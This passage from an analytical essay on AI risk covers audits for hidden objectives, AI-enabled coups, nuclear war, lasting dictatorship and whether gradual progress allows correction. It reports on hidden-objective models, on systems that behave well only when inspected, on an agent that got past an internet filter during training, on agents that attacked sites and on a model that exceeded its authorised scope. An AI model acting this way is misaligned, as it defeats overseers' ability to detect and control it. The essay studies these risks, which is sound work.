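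There is some evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. An auditor would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has, and a real plotter would try harder to hide the evidence than the researchers did.

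Other safeguards involve trade-offs. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one company's secret loyalties, but it also helps a ruler replace a supplier that refuses an order. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance, for example, the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Sharing powerful systems widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to misuse them. Giving courts, legislators and opposition parties access would carry less risk of misuse than releasing the systems to everyone.

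A model can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises it as a coup. This may be hard in a disputed election, where both sides may claim to be defending the constitution, and a model that obeyed the wrong side could decide the outcome. Removing the refusals is dangerous even for the plotters, because they would have to trust AI with enormous power while avoiding scrutiny from people who might find faults in it. If the system turned out to have goals of its own, the coup might put the AI in power instead of the plotters.

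### Three routes to war

AI could lead to war if one country feared falling permanently behind another. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how such a fear can cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting. The stronger country now has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 60 − 15, or 45, from a war today. Its rival is about to deploy AI that will reduce this chance to 20 per cent. After that, the rival can expect 80 − 15, or 65, from a war, so it will never concede more than 35. The stronger country therefore does better by attacking now.

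Both would prefer an even split, but the rival can't credibly promise to respect it once its AI is ready. In this model, a country has a reason to attack only if the fall in its chances of winning, here 40 percentage points, is greater than the combined damage from war, here 30. If a nuclear war would do each side damage worth at least half of what they were fighting over, no fall could be large enough to justify attacking. This is a strong reason to doubt that nuclear powers would start a war over AI.

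Slower progress also makes this route to war less likely. If the balance of power moves by four points a year instead of 40, the two countries can renegotiate as it changes. Without an intelligence explosion, the main danger would come from leaders who wrongly believed that a rival was about to make a breakthrough. These leaders might also choose something short of war, such as sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to let a rival dominate them. The threat of sabotage could discourage such projects, but a country whose data centres had been attacked might retaliate.

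Automation could also lead to war by leaving people too little time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An armed force that waits for a person to make this judgement may respond too late to a real attack, so each side has a reason to automate more of its response. Two automated forces could then provoke each other, much as trading programs did in the flash crash, but unlike the fall in share prices, the deaths could not be reversed.

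In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the governments of eight countries in a simulation. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The results show that developers can't assume a helpful chatbot will be a cautious adviser, but they are weak evidence of how often a modern military system would escalate. The models are now several generations old, and a simulated war has no real consequences.

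Governments also have good reasons not to let AI start a nuclear war, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement doesn't cover the information that decision depends on. If AI detects an attack, interprets it and recommends a response, a president with six minutes to decide may do little more than approve the recommendation.

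AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considers whether AI could help an attacker find weapons that countries hide on mobile launchers and submarines. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of them. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 82 per cent, but if the country then builds up to 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all falls to 37 per cent.

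An attacker would thus need extraordinary accuracy and could never rehearse the whole attack. Defenders can use AI too, for example to make better decoys. I therefore think a successful disarming strike against a large nuclear power is unlikely, though a country with few weapons would be more vulnerable. Fear of such a strike may be the greater danger, because a government that thinks its missiles might not survive has a reason to launch them as soon as it gets a warning. That would make a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous, even if the AI the government feared didn't work.

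Wars could also become deadlier as weapons spread. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists highly effective asymmetric weapons, which let a weak side do great damage to a strong one, among its "decay" scenarios. In these scenarios, AI makes civilisation more fragile and could indirectly lead to extinction.

### What makes AI different

Misuse, tyranny and war are older than AI. Adamczewski thought such dangers were rarely existential in scale. They also arguably come with any powerful technology. Railways, aircraft and nuclear weapons changed the balance of power, and terrorists have used cars and the internet.

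This objection is strongest for war. AI may create new reasons to fight, but so did earlier technologies, and the causes are familiar, such as fear, haste and mistaken beliefs about an enemy. AI makes a larger difference to misuse. Textbooks explain how an experiment should go, but not why a particular attempt failed. Skilled people can suggest what went wrong, but many would refuse to help a terrorist. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed won't refuse, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

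AI differs most from earlier technologies in its effect on tyranny. A rifle makes a soldier more powerful, but the ruler still needs the soldier's consent. Even nuclear weapons need crews to maintain and launch them. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their consent.

However, a danger isn't any smaller just because many technologies pose it. The overlap mainly affects what people should do about the danger, since arms control and vaccines would help whether or not AI was the cause. Scale matters more. Survivors could recover from most terrorist attacks and probably from many wars, so few of these would be existential catastrophes. A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, but only if it were permanent.

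No dictatorship so far has been permanent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have usually softened when a leader died and a less committed successor took over, and that the example of freer countries weakened them. Advanced AI could reduce both pressures. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems could preserve a set of goals exactly and enforce them for millions of years. AI officials could keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after his death.

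A dictatorship would have to be extremely stable to be permanent. If it has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the dictatorship would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Nobody knows whether AI could make a government that secure. The AI systems would have to keep working through disasters, resist tampering and never drift from their instructions, and the argument that they could is theoretical.

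To be an existential catastrophe, the dictatorship would also have to cover the world or be safe from every country outside it. Seizing one country is much easier, so most AI-enabled coups would not be existential catastrophes in themselves. They could lead to one if the country went on to dominate the others, or if dictators took power in every major country and none had any reason to remove the rest.

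## Whether slower progress leaves time to correct mistakes

Without an intelligence explosion, AI systems would probably become dangerous gradually, and people would have years to learn from the systems' failures. Early cars and medicines injured many people, and engineers, courts and regulators made both much safer. If the same happens with AI, the dangers could all be real and still rarely end in catastrophe. This is the strongest objection to the case for danger, because it holds even if AI systems sometimes have bad goals and reckless owners, as long as people keep the damage from becoming permanent.

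### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in the most detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but think the effects on society will come slowly.

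"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI progress into four stages: inventing methods, developing products, deciding to use them and spreading their use through society. A laboratory can make a sudden breakthrough, but the later stages depend on people changing how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies couldn't safely let them learn on busy roads until they could handle quiet ones.

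Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that don't show up in tests. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

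On this view, a badly misaligned system would fail long before anyone gave it much authority. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, which means limiting the harm from failures and recovering from them. Examples include protecting power grids from hackers, giving each AI system access only to what its task requires, and building in automatic shutdowns. After the flash crash, for instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

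Critics have questioned whether we can infer much about later effects from a gradual start. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan, a proponent of the normal-technology framework, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he added that people can stay in control if they keep enough points of oversight in the overall process, and that AI research with no people in it could destroy this balance. If no explosion occurs, the objection that slower progress leaves time to correct mistakes therefore applies under the conditions its own proponents set.

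The economic evidence has mostly supported Kapoor and Narayanan so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted in 2026 that American growth and unemployment looked much as they would with any new general-purpose technology. But in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. A criminal can start using AI at once, without first retraining staff as a hospital must to use it well. They rely on resilience to protect against criminals, and they call governments' work on it so far "underwhelming".

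By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were asking more of governments and other institutions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) says that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reforms, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. Their position therefore allows for a bad outcome if the reforms don't happen.

### Five premises

For people to correct AI's failures in time, five things have to be true:

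1. They notice the harm.
2. They trace it to its cause.
3. Enough of the people and organisations involved agree to act.
4. They can still withdraw or change the systems responsible.
5. They repair problems faster than new ones accumulate.

Suppose people trying to correct a failure have a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of the first four steps. They then succeed 66 per cent of the time. If the failure continues, they can try again, and three independent attempts raise the chance of success to 96 per cent. Slow progress is valuable because it leaves time for these further attempts. But the attempts aren't independent if the same obstacle, such as a powerful company that profits from the failure, blocks each one.

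In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a similar argument, in which humanity passes several checkpoints before AI could destroy it. At these checkpoints, people could decline to build a dangerous system, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a checkpoint helps only if people recognise that they have reached it and cooperate to stop.

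### Noticing the harm

OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company caught this serious failure before it could affect the public, which is the kind of early correction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and the model was highly capable and commercially valuable.

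Testing has also missed failures that seem obvious in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, whose developers apparently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns, and a Google image generator that the company seemingly never tested on historical figures. They add that neither product could do much harm. More powerful systems will probably be tested more thoroughly, but they will also be able to do more, so testers will have to think of more things to test.

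Early tests are best at catching incompetence. They would catch the robot that steals paperclips, but a system that behaves well only when it expects an inspection would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and point out that inspectors have advantages, since they can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. There has been some progress in examining those internal workings. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes a claim from autumn 2026 that most individual neurons in a neural network have a single meaning that researchers can label. He thought the first reactions exaggerated its importance but still called it excellent news.

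Even when a company notices a failure, outsiders may not hear about it for some time. OpenAI's agents probed American government websites over the summer of 2026, and the company disclosed this only in late September. Months passed before the Medicare portal breach was disclosed. During the delay, other organisations can't check whether they have the same weakness, and legislators may be writing rules without knowing about the failure that would have mattered most to them.

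### Finding the cause

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the software was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, became the leader in safety, while its rival Cruise deployed cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to Waymo's success, although four companies are too few to establish this.

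Social media has gone less well. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

This concession matters because the slow dangers are mostly of the second kind. If voters become less informed or workers lose bargaining power, there is no single event to investigate. Small effects can also be very hard to measure. Suppose an AI system raises the share of users who make some ruinous decision each year from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. With 500 million users, that is 500,000 extra people a year. But a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting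 the difference, and once nearly everyone used the system, it would be difficult to find a comparison group.

Investigators also have to know what to look for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers didn't foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while many people had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which hadn't happened. They propose collecting much more evidence about how people use AI, through research funding, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help, particularly if governments started before almost everyone used the systems, while they could still compare users with non-users.

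### Agreeing to act

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, no leading company joined. Swoboda and colleagues took this as evidence that companies wouldn't act responsibly when the stakes were higher, but the events of 2026 have weakened that inference.

OpenAI interrupted its work at least twice. It paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The company promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

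These pauses were expensive, and no law required them. But OpenAI was responding to incidents that it could trace to its own agents and that embarrassed it publicly. A company might be much less willing to stop for a harm spread across an industry, since its rivals would be contributing to the harm too. The proposals for companies to slow down together are meant to solve this problem.

Companies and the American government have reached one weak agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that the accord gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, which they might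 otherwise have avoided for fear of breaking competition law. This may be its most useful effect. By late November, he expected some joint guardrails (*AI #196*).

Binding rules are taking longer. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of a federal law in the United States disagree about how strict it should be. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft bill similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker.

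These delays fit Krakovna's warning about slow institutions. She added that even if people kept overall control of the rate of progress, a few zealous researchers could still take it too far.

A simple calculation shows how large the delay can be. Take a law signed in July 2026 that requires audits from January 2028, 18 months later. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which is roughly the pace Anthropic reported in June 2026. Over 18 months it would grow by a factor of

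2^(18/4) ≈ 23

If the best system could do eight-hour tasks when the law was signed, auditors would be examining systems that could do tasks of about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

A 23-fold increase in task length does not imply a 23-fold increase in harm. Task length measures what a system can do about half the time, mostly in work that is easy to check. The harm it does depends on who uses it, how much authority they give it and how well others can defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that most organisations take far longer than 18 months to adopt a new capability. The trend could slow, companies could prepare before the deadline, and better AI could help the auditors. The calculation does show that the people who wrote the rules had experience only of much weaker systems. Legislators could allow for this by making some duties start when a model reaches a certain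 capability, whatever the date.

### Withdrawing a system

A developer can most easily withdraw a system before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Withdrawing it is harder after release, and impossible once people have downloaded the model.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could shut down a superintelligent system, because it would anticipate the attempt, copy itself and make itself indispensable. This argument is much weaker for systems that are only about as capable as people. Such systems would make mistakes, leave traces and depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. Without an intelligence explosion, the period in which people can shut AI down should therefore last longer.

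Even if slower progress leaves time to turn off a misaligned system, people may not be willing to do it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, isn't satisfied with the answer that people will fix misalignment early. He thinks the problem may be visible but still hard to fix, and that a flawed system may be "aligned enough" to be useful while its abilities are limited. Its owner then has a reason to keep using it.

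Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 1,000 claims a day and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. The errors cost the company $10,000 a day in appeals and compensation, but the system saves $50,000 a day in wages, so the company is $40,000 a day better off with the flawed system than without it. A few years later, the company has dismissed its claims staff, and the system also sets prices and manages investments. The flaw that once affected ten claims a day may now affect the whole business, and the company can't switch the system off without closing.

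Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. The argument works well when the owner bears the losses from those errors, but less well when customers or the public do, and they accept that companies have often neglected safety in such cases. They cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where regulation eventually made companies pay for their own carelessness and stopped them from competing by neglecting safety. If regulators similarly made the insurer pay $100,000 a day for its errors, it would stop using the system until someone had fixed it.

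Narayanan and Kapoor also hope that people will keep control without approving every decision. They think requiring such approval usually fails, because the person ends up agreeing to everything or a less careful competitor wins. Monitoring and audits are cheaper, so they may survive competition better. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI work unsupervised for longer, but they expect the added risk to discourage this. It will do so only as long as companies can see the risk and would suffer from it themselves.

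Shah expects people to deal with the problem. He attributes this mostly to a general faith in humanity, since he says nobody has given a good detailed account of why misalignment wouldn't happen or how people would fix it. *AI as Normal Technology*, published several years later, gives part of such an account, especially for systems whose failures hurt their owners.

### Repairing faster than problems accumulate

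People can correct thousands of individual failures and still fall behind. Suppose an organisation can repair 20 problems a month. At first 10 new ones appear each month, but that number grows by 5 per cent a month as AI takes on more work.

| Month | New problems that month | Unrepaired problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11 | 0 |
| 12 | about 18 | 0 |
| 24 | about 32 | about 60 |
| 36 | about 58 | about 360 |

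The organisation repairs every mistake for 14 months before falling behind, so its early record would suggest that correction works. If its capacity for repair also grew by 5 per cent a month, it would never fall behind. To judge whether correction will keep working, it is therefore more useful to know whether the capacity for repair is growing as fast as the use of AI than whether early repairs succeeded.

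Automation could help people correct mistakes in time. In August 2026, Anthropic studied the automated repair of alignment failures. If AI systems can find and fix one another's flaws, better AI would speed up repair as well as create new problems. But it is difficult to judge whether a repair has worked. A system that optimises for a test might remove only the visible symptom, and different models often make the same mistakes, so one may miss another's. Automated repair is most promising where people can verify the result independently, for example by checking that an attacker can no longer exploit a security flaw.

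Cybersecurity also offers the best historical case for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Attackers could use the tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. The transition was rough, and at one point a 15-year-old brought down leading shopping sites, but society coped without restricting access to computers.

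A fix still has to reach everyone who needs it. In the autumn of 2026, someone leaked a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, a day before the fix was ready. Mowshowitz called it probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity, partly because of several unrelated incidents, and expected many small websites never to recover. A large company can install a fix within hours, but a school or a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about the organisations most at risk from AI-assisted attacks, and want governments to pay to defend them.

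They blame the slow progress on resilience on the way American government works. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. But they think restrictions on access gain only a few months. If a government relied on restrictions and neglected everything else, the damage would be greater once the restrictions failed.

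One of the measures they recommended in May was better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Mowshowitz reports that the United States had a national policy on it by late November, and six months is fast for a government. The policy is a good example of resilience because it would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reported in the autumn that the White House was cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. Losing an independent tester would make new failures harder to find.

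The most direct evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. About two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. If the low rate is genuine, OpenAI may have repaired a serious fault in weeks, and a company that could repeat this with each model would have a good answer to Shah. But two months of work on one model is weak evidence about whether governments could repair a failure that involved a whole economy.

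### One rogue system or many ordinary ones

Extra time helps most against a single dangerous system. Its developer is responsible for it, everyone else has a reason to stop it, and each month of testing is another chance to find the fault. If testers have a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault in any given month, their chance of finding it is about 2 per cent in a week and 92 per cent in two years.

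Extra time helps less when many companies or countries cause the harm together. In the production web scenario, for example, people may understand the problem for years while each company continues because its rivals do. More time gives the companies more opportunities to negotiate, but it doesn't change what each gains by refusing to agree. It also gives them longer to become dependent on AI and to lobby against restrictions.

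Slow progress still makes such a failure less likely. It would end in catastrophe only if people kept mishandling a visible problem for years, with their own lives at stake. The responses to COVID-19 and to the approach of the Second World War show that governments can ignore serious warnings, but neither is an exact precedent.

Slower progress could therefore reduce the total risk and change which dangers make up most of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that with fast progress the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent from a single rogue system and 4 per cent from many interacting ones. If slow progress reduced these to 1 and 3 per cent, the total would fall from 12 per cent to 4, but interacting systems' share of it would rise from a third to three-quarters. Someone who expects slow progress can thus be less worried overall and still have good reason to work on competition, institutions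 and the distribution of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this conclusion. They write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and the erosion of democracy become far more important than the catastrophic risks. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they compare them with the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and then political movements against them. The comparison gives some reason to expect that people will respond to slow harms, but less reason to expect the response to succeed, because factory owners still needed the workers who were demanding change.
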